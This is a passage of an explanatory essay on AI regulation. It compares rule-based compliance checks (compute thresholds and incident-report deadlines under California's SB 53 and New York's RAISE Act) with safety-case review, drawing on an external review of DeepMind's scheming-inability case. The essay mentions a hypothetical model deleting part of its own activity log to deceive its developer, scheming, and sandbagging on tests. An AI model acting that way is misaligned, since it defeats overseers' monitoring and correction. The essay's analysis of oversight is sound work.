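# Rules or Regulator Judgement: How Consistently Can the Safety of AI Developers Be Assessed?

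## Rules, safety cases and the question of consistent assessment

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments have begun to require these companies to assess and limit the risks their models pose, so somebody has to judge whether a given company has done enough. This assessor may be a regulator's official, an inspector, an auditor or an outside reviewer.

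Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to release it. One assessor uses a prescribed test with a fixed set of questions, a scoring method and a pass mark. She checks that the company ran the test and that the model's score meets the pass mark. Another assessor, looking at the same company and model, receives a long document in which the company argues that the model is safe enough to release. He reads the evidence, looks for flaws in the reasoning and decides whether the argument convinces him. The usual view is that any competent assessor would reach the same verdict using the test, but that the verdict on the argument depends on who reads it.

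*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese national standard in effect since November 2025, requires providers of generative AI services to ensure that at least 90 percent of sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed types of risk. The pass mark is a number, but someone still has to judge whether a particular output contains a risk.

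For the other kind, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026) externally reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, with six people each working about one day a week for three months. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its argument, and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers therefore adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A team that set the threshold at 100,000 deaths would have reviewed a different claim and might well have reached a different conclusion.

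### Rules, broad standards and safety cases

A rule specifies in advance what people must or must not do in given circumstances. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995), a study of nursing-home regulation, gives its form as "in circumstance X, do Y or not-Y". A broad standard names a goal or outcome and leaves open how to reach it. Legal writers mostly call this a "standard", and writers on AI policy often call it a "principle"; "broad" distinguishes it from technical standards like the Chinese one, whose 90 percent threshold is a rule. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) explains the difference with the stock example of driving speed. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because only the driver's speed determines whether it has been broken. A law against driving faster "than is reasonable" is a broad standard, and whoever applies it has to consider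 the weather, the traffic and the road.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular context of use. The definition comes from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport once relied on detailed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases grew out of that criticism. They now appear in leading AI developers' safety policies and in international research agendas, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026).

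Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In an illustrative sketch, they call the risk unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that together imply it, such as that the model lacks each of the capabilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. The evidence for these claims can be test results, expert opinion, or reports from red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the techniques people use to get more out of it. Once improvement exceeds this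 allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

DeepMind's document has all four parts, though some are clearer than others. Its objective is to avoid severe harm. The argument is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances), and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of this combination. The evidence comes from tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity. The scope is "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether that included all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

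The developer normally writes the safety case. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator, then acts on it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a UK AI Security Institute post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a process in which a red team reviews the case. The red team either returns it to the writer with comments or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. According to the same post, nobody yet knows how to write full and correct safety cases for frontier systems. Where a regulator both reviews the case and decides on it, both steps depend on the same body's judgement.

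A safety case concerns one system, while a safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and reducing risks across all its models. In a safety case, a developer may argue that it followed its framework, but Buhl and colleagues hold that it must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays within the framework's limits is safe enough.

A safety case is the means by which a developer shows that it has met a requirement, usually a broad standard such as "the model must not pose unacceptable risk". A regulator could combine rules and standards, with a rule that every developer must submit a safety case before release and a broad standard for what the case has to establish. Braithwaite and Braithwaite had such mixtures in mind when they described the world as "full of rules about standards and standards about rules". An assessor can easily check whether a developer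 submitted its case on time, but judging whether the argument is adequate takes more work.

Rules and broad standards are best thought of as two ends of a spectrum. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who broke the 65 mph limit to avoid a collision, Korobkin still counts the limit as a rule. If judges excuse speeding often and unpredictably, drivers are in effect subject to a standard that requires them to drive reasonably. A standard can also become more like a rule. Suppose landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, a court finds an apartment without heating uninhabitable, and later courts treat this finding as binding. Heating is then governed by a rule, while a leaky roof may still call for a judgement on the facts.

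A single requirement on AI developers can be written at any point along the same range. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses model testing as an example. The most abstract version would require developers to use "adequate methods" to test their systems. A more specific version would set out the kinds of test, the capabilities to look for and the involvement of independent third parties. In the most specific version, the regulator would prescribe a detailed testing regime. One law can contain requirements at several points along this range, and a requirement can move along it as knowledge improves.

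In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides its content afterwards. Adding detail therefore does not by itself turn a broad standard into a rule. A speed limit is a rule even though it is very short, whereas official guidance on safety cases could run to hundreds of pages and still leave the decisive question of whether a particular argument is good enough until the review.

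### How rules and safety cases compare

Buhl and colleagues compare rules and safety cases as ways for a regulator to assess compliance. On consistency of enforcement, they write that with rules, "compliance is assessed in a consistent, objective way," whereas with safety cases, "regulator judgment plays a key role in assessing compliance."

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Regulators may struggle to specify adequate practices, and rules can go out of date | Developers choose the methods that suit the system, and have reason to invent better ones |
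| Responsibility | Regulators must identify adequate practices, with less information and expertise | Developers must identify them, and usually know more |
| Transparency | Rules are typically public, clear-cut and of manageable length | Cases may be confidential, long and technical, so outsiders struggle to check the regulator's work |
| Gaming | Rules may contain loopholes | A weak case may pass because the review is subjective |
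| Capture by industry | Lobbyists may find rulemaking the easier target | Subjective review leaves room for favours, and regulators may come to depend on industry's expertise |
| Cost to the developer | Often lower, with more legal certainty, unless the rules are badly specified | Higher, with less legal certainty |
| Cost to the regulator | Cheap to check, expensive to write and keep current | Expensive to review, possibly cheaper to set up |

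Buhl and colleagues call neither approach preferable in the abstract, since the choice depends on the regulator and the industry in question.

The table's entry on consistency oddly contrasts a result with a method. "Consistent" means that assessors reach the same verdicts, while "judgment" describes how they reach them. The reader has to infer that judgement produces inconsistent verdicts, and the table gives no figures on how often assessors agree under either approach. Elsewhere, the paper urges developers and governments to work towards agreement on the "bar" that a safety case must clear, partly so that reviewers can assess cases consistently, which suggests that safety-case review could become consistent.

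Schuett and colleagues take much the same view of rules. They describe checking compliance as "mostly mechanical", say that regulators typically have little discretion, and warn that principles can lead to bias or arbitrariness. Their agreement adds only limited support, because Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and Leonie Koessler co-wrote both papers, and both draw on the same general literature about regulation. The view is a reasonable expectation about how rules work, but it needs checking against what assessors actually do.

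### Consistency, objectivity, validity and predictability

The phrase "consistent, objective" covers at least two virtues, though it sounds like one. Readers also tend to take it to mean that the verdict is right and that the developer could have predicted it.

Consistency is the extent to which similar cases get the same verdict, regardless of who assesses them or when. Measurement researchers call this reliability. One can test it by giving the same file to several assessors working independently and counting how often they agree.

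Validity is the extent to which a verdict is correct. Braithwaite and Braithwaite use the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long to show that consistent measurements can be wrong. Everyone who measures a 13-inch board with it will get the same wrong answer, 12 inches, whenever they measure. More measurements with the same ruler would increase the agreement without correcting the error.

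A prescribed test for AI models can go wrong in this way. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities through prompting, tools and further training. Schuett and colleagues point out that it can raise measured capabilities significantly and that the best approach differs between models. If a regulator prescribed a test protocol with weak elicitation, assessors could apply it identically to every developer, agree on every score, and still pass a model whose dangerous abilities the protocol never brought out.

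A verdict that a developer has complied with a rule can be correct even if the model is unsafe, because it shows only that the developer ran the prescribed test and passed. A reviewer who accepts a safety case makes the larger claim that the model is safe enough, and so has more room to be wrong.

Objectivity is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* discusses several meanings, including faithfulness to the facts and freedom from personal bias. An earlier version of the entry distinguishes the objectivity of a product, which represents the world accurately, from the objectivity of a process, which does not depend on the values or bias of the person carrying it out. For a verdict, product objectivity is roughly the same as validity. People who praise rules usually have process objectivity in mind. Measuring with the 13-inch ruler is highly objective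 in this second sense, since nobody's preferences affect the reading.

Freedom from bias does not guarantee agreement, either. Two fair-minded reviewers can read the same ambiguous test results and differ over how much they prove. Conversely, reviewers who all trained at the same company might agree on nearly everything because they share its blind spots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a cruder way to get agreement, a rule that the person of higher rank or greater experience is always right. An agency that followed this rule would issue consistent verdicts, though they could change when a new senior reviewer took over.

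An assessment that relies on judgement may still be objective. The same entry reports the view of the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin that scientists have no mechanical procedure for establishing experimental facts, but can settle disputes by reasoned judgement, using checks such as calibrating instruments and ruling out sources of error. The sociologist Harry Collins objects that what counts as "reasonable" is itself a social matter. If Franklin is right, judgement can be disciplined without being mechanical, and is compatible with objectivity. Even if Collins is right, the results need not be arbitrary.

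Predictability is the extent to which a developer can tell in advance what verdict it will get. Korobkin makes it central to the distinction between rules and standards. Under a rule, people with good legal advice can know with reasonable certainty, before they act, how the law will treat them. He also shows that decisions can be consistent without being predictable. If four courts in a row, each reasoning from scratch, find that an apartment without heating is uninhabitable, their decisions are consistent, but the law remains a standard because no court has bound the next one. The first landlord would have had no earlier decisions to go by, and even a fifth could only extrapolate from the four decisions.

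A frontier developer could be in the first landlord's position if its regulator's reviewers all applied the same unpublished threshold. Their verdicts would agree, but the developer would learn the threshold by failing to meet it. Verdicts can also be predictable but inconsistent. A company that knows it will be assigned a lenient reviewer can confidently predict its verdict, while a competitor with an equally good case fails under a stricter reviewer. Broad standards are sometimes quite predictable. Korobkin observes that a manufacturer may find it cheaper to follow a standard of commercial reasonableness, which means doing what others in the trade do, than to learn a complicated set of rules.

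The claim that rules bring consistent assessment and safety cases do not divides into several questions that evidence could answer separately. Do assessors who check precise rules agree with one another? Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that precise rules did not guarantee agreement, at least among nursing-home inspectors. How much judgement goes into deciding that a developer has followed a rule, and at which steps? When two reviewers disagree about a safety case, do they disagree about the facts, the reasoning, or how much risk is acceptable? If assessors do agree, how would anyone find out whether they are right? And if some variation in judgement is unavoidable, how much of it can a regulator remove, and how much can developers fairly be asked to accept?

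## How compliance with a rule is assessed

To check compliance with a rule, an assessor finds the rule that applies, establishes the facts, decides whether they fall under the rule's terms, records a verdict and chooses a consequence. For a traffic officer with a radar gun, most of this takes seconds. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses such an officer to show how a rule limits the person who applies it. Under a limit of 55 miles per hour, she can measure speeds and issue tickets, but she cannot decide what speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers to excuse. If her orders were to "ensure safe driving", she would have to decide both.

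Two American laws on frontier developers contain limits that look much like the officer's. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and both give developers a fixed time to report serious incidents. An assessor must decide a good deal before she can apply either of these limits.

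### From the rule to the penalty

Finding the right rule is easy when a law has one provision on the subject and defines its terms once. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "critical safety incident" twice. In the chapter on reporting incidents to the state, the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine what it does) counts if it causes death or bodily injury. In the chapter on whistleblowers, theft that causes only a loss of property also counts. An assessor who used the wrong definition might demand a report that the developer was not required to file. Assessors who know about both definitions should agree on which one applies, because the act assigns each to its own chapter. They have a choice only when two rules cover the same conduct.

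Assessors agree on the facts when an instrument or a complete record settles the question. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, distinguishes uncertainty about what the law requires, uncertainty about the facts, and uncertainty about how a decision-maker will apply the law to the facts. He thinks that, for people deciding how to act, uncertainty about the facts may well be much greater than uncertainty about the law. Careful drafting can make the law clearer, but if a training log is incomplete, assessors still have to estimate what is missing, and an exact threshold will not make their estimates agree.

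The assessor then has to decide whether the facts fall under the rule's terms. People will rarely dispute whether a report arrived, but they can agree on the facts and still disagree about how words such as "material" and "reasonable" apply. According to Muchmore, the outcome can depend on the decision-maker's competence, the range of attitudes among those who might decide, their susceptibility to outside influence, and how much the decision will affect later ones. He doubts that people will ever stop thinking that the choice of judge or official can matter in a borderline case.

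A verdict of "complied" or "did not comply" hides many small differences of opinion, because two assessors may both pass a document that one considers excellent and the other mediocre. When a document only just passes or fails, however, a slight difference of opinion can change the verdict. Illinois has enacted a law similar to SB 53 that requires independent audits, in which auditors must evaluate "substantial compliance", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An auditor who finds that a company published a required document four days late therefore has to judge whether the delay matters. Counting violations can also be difficult. SB 53 sets penalties per violation, and a transparency report that leaves out two of the required summaries might be one violation or two.

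Choosing the consequence of a violation is the least rule-bound step in these laws. SB 53 bases the penalty, up to $1 million, on the severity of the violation but contains no scale of severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and may decide not to. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Two companies could therefore be found to have missed the same deadline by the same number of days, and only the larger would risk a penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's ceiling is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These ceilings limit how far officials can differ over the sum, but leave them wide discretion below it.

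### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators use it as a stand-in for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the model might be. SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) both define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Both laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores) and "other material modifications".

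| Computing used for | Does it count under the two laws? |
|---|---|
| The original training run | Yes |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Other changes to the model | Only if "material", which neither law defines |
| Generating synthetic training data with another model | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then train a smaller one | Not mentioned |
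| Trial runs that the developer abandoned | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and another 3 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems for it. The total is 10 percent below the threshold if only the training counts, but 20 percent above it if writing the problems counts too. One assessor could treat the problems as an input, like a library of scanned books, and leave them out. Another could point out that the total "shall include" the listed kinds of computing, which does not rule out others. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide what counts, because the model generates huge numbers of attempts during training and that computing is included, while the computing used to generate similar text beforehand for fine-tuning might not be.

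Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises a larger problem. The smaller model can acquire much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the compute used to train the stronger model counts towards the smaller model's total, a small model built to run on a phone becomes a frontier model whenever it is distilled from one. If it does not count, a company could distil a competitor's model into a highly capable one and stay outside the law. This matters less for a company that distils its own frontier model, since it is already a frontier developer, but it still affects which of the company's models need a transparency report.

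The original 2025 bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, as reasonably assessed by the company itself. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the article containing this rule and replaced it with one whose compute definition matches California's. An assessor might infer that legislators wanted to exclude distilled models, or that they wanted the same wording as California and never decided the question.

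The threshold can apply before the total compute is known, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" enough compute. At that stage the assessor needs evidence of the company's plans, which can change.

### Timing an incident report

The deadlines for reporting incidents are exact. California allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours, which under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) run either from a "determination" that an incident has occurred or from learning enough facts for "a reasonable belief" that it has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but counts only from the reasonable belief, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require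 it to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

In a hypothetical case, an automated monitor flags on 1 March that a model used inside the company that built it has deleted part of its own activity log. On 3 March an engineer reads the rest of the log and tells a colleague that the deletion looks like deliberate deception. An internal panel concludes on 10 March that this was a critical safety incident, and the company reports it on 12 March. The report is on time in California, even if discovery dates from the monitor's alert. In Illinois it is six days late if the engineer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, but on time if the panel was the first to have them.

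In New York, whether a company reported on time depends on how one reads the word "or" in the law. A company could argue that it complied by reporting within 72 hours of its determination. But then it could postpone the deadline by postponing the panel's meeting, and the words about reasonable belief would add nothing. An assessor would probably count from whichever date came first. When the governor signed the law in December 2025, her memo on the agreed amendments, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination. The law's current wording makes delay harder to exploit than a deadline that ran only from the determination, but somebody has to judge which facts were sufficient and whether one engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

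All this assumes that the deletion was a critical safety incident. California and New York use the same four-part definition. Three parts involve harm that has already happened, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk is defined separately, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Those figures are precise, but nobody can measure how much more likely such an event becomes when a model deletes part of a log. A company's panel and a state official could read the same file and disagree in good faith. If the panel decides that no incident occurred, the company has no report to file, and the state may never learn of the deletion.

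The reporting forms in both states must also require developers to explain why an incident qualifies. This explanation is a short argument to an official, a little like the argument in a safety case, even though the requirement itself is a deadline.

### Verdicts that defeat the purpose

Even if assessors settled all these questions of wording, some of their verdicts would still defeat the rule's purpose. Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fails to serve the reason for having it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, uses age as a rough proxy for responsible driving. It is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it admits some reckless older drivers. Similarly, a restaurant's "no dogs allowed" rule, applied to the letter, excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not exclude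 a bear.

A model can exceed the compute threshold and be harmless, and a distilled model far below it can still be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The incident definition also has a gap. Under its clause on stolen weights, the theft of a frontier model's weights does not count as a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been hurt, which is arguably when a warning would be most useful.

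An assessor could correct such cases by deciding each one according to the rule's purpose. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, and it turns the rule into a rule of thumb. The waiter who admits the guide dog then has to consider admitting a calm spaniel. Assessors applying a rule agree largely because they do not reconsider its purpose in every case, so a regulator that wants this agreement has to accept some bad verdicts. There are compromises, though each returns some judgement to the assessor. An assessor may depart from the rule but count the value of having a rule as a reason not to. Muchmore also cites Cass Sunstein's "Problems with Rules", which lists intermediate forms such as presumptions and "rules with excuses".

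Over-inclusion is usually easier to correct than under-inclusion. Schauer observes that an official who makes an exception seems to claim less authority than one who extends a rule beyond its words. A regulator could excuse a harmless model above the compute threshold without much controversy, but if it imposed duties on a dangerous model below the threshold, the developer would have a good case that it had exceeded its powers. This is a problem for safety because the models that under-inclusion misses can hurt people.

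Companies may also look for gaps in the rules. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the UK government, reports that some studies attribute the collapses of Enron and WorldCom to accountants who complied creatively with detailed accounting rules. An assessor can apply such rules correctly and consistently and still find that misleading accounts comply.

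### Diver's three tests

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver proposes three tests of how well a rule is written. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts. This sense of transparency is different from making information public. A rule is accessible if people can apply it without excessive effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour that the rulemaker wanted.

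Diver compares three rules for deciding when airline pilots must stop flying. A ban after the sixtieth birthday is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many fit pilots and may keep some unfit ones in the air. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" comes closer to the aim of grounding only unsafe pilots, but people will interpret it very differently. The third rule uses tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. It could separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite accurately, but it would be laborious to use. Exceptions to the age limit raise the same problems. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, and a clear one, for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, has little to do with flying.

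Diver also suggests an experiment in which a random sample of the people a rule is meant for apply it to a set of hypothetical cases. How often they agree with one another measures transparency, how often they give the answers the rulemaker wanted measures congruence, and how long they take measures accessibility. Transparency in this sense is the same as consistency, and congruence is close to validity. Diver's example of a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would score perfectly on consistency and terribly on validity. He calls these measures expensive proxies for the values behind them.

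The experiment would at least guard against judging a rule by its wording alone. Diver notes that if everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague rule would be as transparent as the age limit. Conversely, a numerical threshold such as 10^26 is less transparent than it looks if developers and officials count different runs towards it.

SB 53 requires a check of this kind, though without the experiment. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider whether the definitions still pick out models at the frontier, which is a question about congruence.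 Verification by outsiders is a useful addition to Diver's list, because a developer may know its total to within a few percent while the regulator has to rely on what the developer reports.

### Choosing among many rules

Schauer names legal realism as a school that attacks the idea that legal decisions simply apply existing rules. One version of the realist objection is that a rulebook with many precise rules gives an assessor more freedom, because she can choose which ones to invoke. After the late report about the deleted log, an Attorney General might pursue the missed deadline, a failure to follow the company's own safety framework, or a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 allows a penalty for any of them. The same official might do nothing about the same facts at another company.

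This objection has some support. Decker found that in some fields having too many rules had led to confusion and inconsistent enforcement, though he also says there is little systematic empirical work. Muchmore argues that beyond a certain point, adding complexity makes legal requirements less certain.

The usual reply is that a choice among narrow rules is easier to check and appeal than a broad judgement. If the Attorney General alleges a late report, the company knows it has to contest what happened, when it knew, or when it reported, and a court can examine each point. An official who concludes that a company poses "unacceptable risk" can also give reasons, but a court has less to test them against. Schauer bases his discussion of whether rules should bind officials largely on how rules allocate power, and passes over the arguments from certainty and predictability as frequently overstated.

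This reply works well for companies that officials treat too harshly. It is much weaker for leniency, because nobody appeals against a charge that an official never brought. In California, outsiders would struggle even to notice leniency, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A competitor that suspects favouritism cannot request them to compare cases.

### When the usual view of rules holds

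Buhl and colleagues are partly right that assessment against rules is consistent and objective. An assessor's opinion of a company cannot change a limit such as 10^26 operations or 72 hours, but it can influence which companies she investigates, how she reads a word like "material", and how large a penalty she seeks. Precise rules therefore make assessment more objective mainly after she has chosen whom to investigate and before she seeks a penalty, and only if she can obtain reliable records and the people applying the rule understand its terms the same way. Only measurement can show whether they do, and nursing-home inspectors have disagreed even about precise rules.

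Consistency also depends on how close a case is to the limit a rule sets. A developer whose main training run took 5 × 10^26 operations is above the threshold however assessors count synthetic data, and one that used 10^24 operations in total, with no help from a larger model, is below it. Assessors who disagreed about the counting method would still reach the same verdict on each company. Similarly, the exact date on which the company discovered the deleted log did not matter under California's 15-day limit but decided the case under a 72-hour limit. Unclear terms produce inconsistent verdicts mostly near the limit, and developers partly control how many cases fall there. A company that wants to avoid the law's duties has good reason to plan a training run that stops just below the threshold, where the verdict depends most on which operations the assessor counts.

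## How a safety case is reviewed

An assessor reviewing a safety case has to settle what the case covers and what level of safety is enough. She also has to check that the conclusion follows from the premises, look for doubts that would undermine it, and weigh the evidence. Then she judges how much doubt remains and decides whether to accept the case.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes one of several ways safety engineers divide up this work, a four-stage process by the safety engineer Tim Kelly. Reviewers start by working out what the argument is and criticise it only in the last stage. The first step can be a large job. A case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

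The six-person external review of DeepMind's scheming case shows what the steps involve for a frontier model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, summarise it as looking at a case from three perspectives. Reviewers ask whether the argument for safety is sound (the positive perspective), look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step of the argument if true (the negative perspective), and ask whether any unresolved defeaters are acceptable (the residual perspective). The goal is confidence so well founded that no credible doubt could still change the conclusion. Reviewers have to decide which doubts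 are credible, so they rely on judgement throughout, even when they follow the method exactly.

### Fixing the scope and the pass mark

The reviewers first had to decide which claim to test, because DeepMind stated it differently in different places. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind says the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Most of the accompanying text is about severe harm through scheming, which is a narrower claim. In the abstract, DeepMind calls the model "almost certainly incapable", which is a weaker one. A reviewer who tests the version in the diagram also has to consider accidents and other failures that don't involve scheming.

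The reviewers also had to guess why DeepMind wrote the case. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public document describing the model, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. Between them, the reviewers came up with 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to preventing regulation. They chose to hold the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which is much more demanding than the standard for a research paper.

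The reviewers then set their own threshold for severe harm, borrowing from a scale used by the UK's National Protective Security Authority, on which 101 to 1,000 deaths count as severe. They also consulted New York's RAISE Act, which sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Clymer and colleagues, in an influential early paper on safety cases for AI, had in mind thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 500 people would therefore count as severe under the reviewers' threshold and New York's, but would not reach the death toll that Clymer and colleagues use.

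The unclear phrase "internal deployment" mattered because the reviewers wanted to demand evidence in proportion to the danger. Like car-safety engineers, they rated how bad the harm could be, how many people or systems were exposed to it, and how easily someone could stop it once it began. Exposure would be greatest if staff across Google used the model, since some of them run services with billions of users. The reviewers thought exposure would be substantial even if only DeepMind's staff used it, so they rated the system highly critical despite the ambiguity. But they could not say which oversight arrangements to examine.

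The reviewers also had to decide what to count as part of the system. DeepMind mostly tested the language model by itself. The reviewers instead modelled a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the software that feeds the model its instructions, its memory, its tools, the automated monitors and the people who approve its work. The language model may gain abilities it lacks by itself when the other components give it information and access. A reviewer who counts only the language model as the system will therefore find DeepMind's tests far more relevant than one who counts all eleven components.

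The remaining issue is the acceptance criterion. Top-level claims in safety cases often take a yes-or-no form, such as that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the question of how confident anyone needs to be in such a claim. DeepMind did not state a required level of confidence, and neither did Barrett and colleagues, who thought the argument too incomplete for an estimate of confidence to be worth making. They noted that for systems capable of severe harm, engineers typically have to show a probability of failure of around one in a billion, and that in conventional industries no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside. If a regulator applied that standard to frontier AI, every case that relied on behavioural tests alone would fail, however good the tests were.

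DeepMind could have quickly cleared up most of these ambiguities by saying who would use the model and for what. But more information about Gemini would not settle how many deaths count as severe, or how small a chance of them is acceptable. Those are value judgements, and two reviewers who agree on every fact can still disagree about them.

### Checking that the conclusion follows

Checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises looks like the most mechanical step. Logicians call an argument that passes this check valid, which is a different sense of the word from the validity of a verdict. DeepMind's premises were that a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. Anyone trained in logic should agree that if both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm.

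Barrett and colleagues still recorded several faults at this stage. The guidance they used for laying out claims, arguments and evidence discourages arguments of the form "it lacks either this or that", because a reader often needs both halves to be confident. They recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, because a stealthy model without situational awareness might get the information it needs from its instructions. This is a doubt about DeepMind's first premise, since it suggests that a model could cause severe harm with only one of the two abilities. Whether to call the flaw one of form or substance is partly a matter of taste, but the choice affects how serious it looks and what the developer has to do to fix it.

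They also objected that DeepMind attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. One reviewer could treat this as untidy presentation because the reasoning is easy enough to guess, while another could say that without the explanation there is no argument to review.

Flawed reasoning is common enough in safety cases to make the check worthwhile. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies. But identifying a fallacy often takes judgement too. For example, the strength of the argument "We looked for the ability and did not find it, so the model does not have it" depends on how hard the developer looked, and only someone who knows the tests can judge that.

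### Searching for defeaters

A defeater can rebut a claim, by giving a reason to think it false, or undercut it, by giving a reason to think that the evidence does not support it. Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is an undercutting defeater for DeepMind's case. It would make a low score poor evidence that Gemini lacks the abilities in question, without showing that Gemini has them.

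Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters in their analysis of the argument's logic, and note that DeepMind had already raised 10 of them. These 10 include the possibility that AI systems receive weaker oversight than human employees do, and that the few human scores used for comparison were noisy. DeepMind thought its case would hold for the near future despite these doubts, but the reviewers thought the unresolved doubts left it incomplete.

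DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

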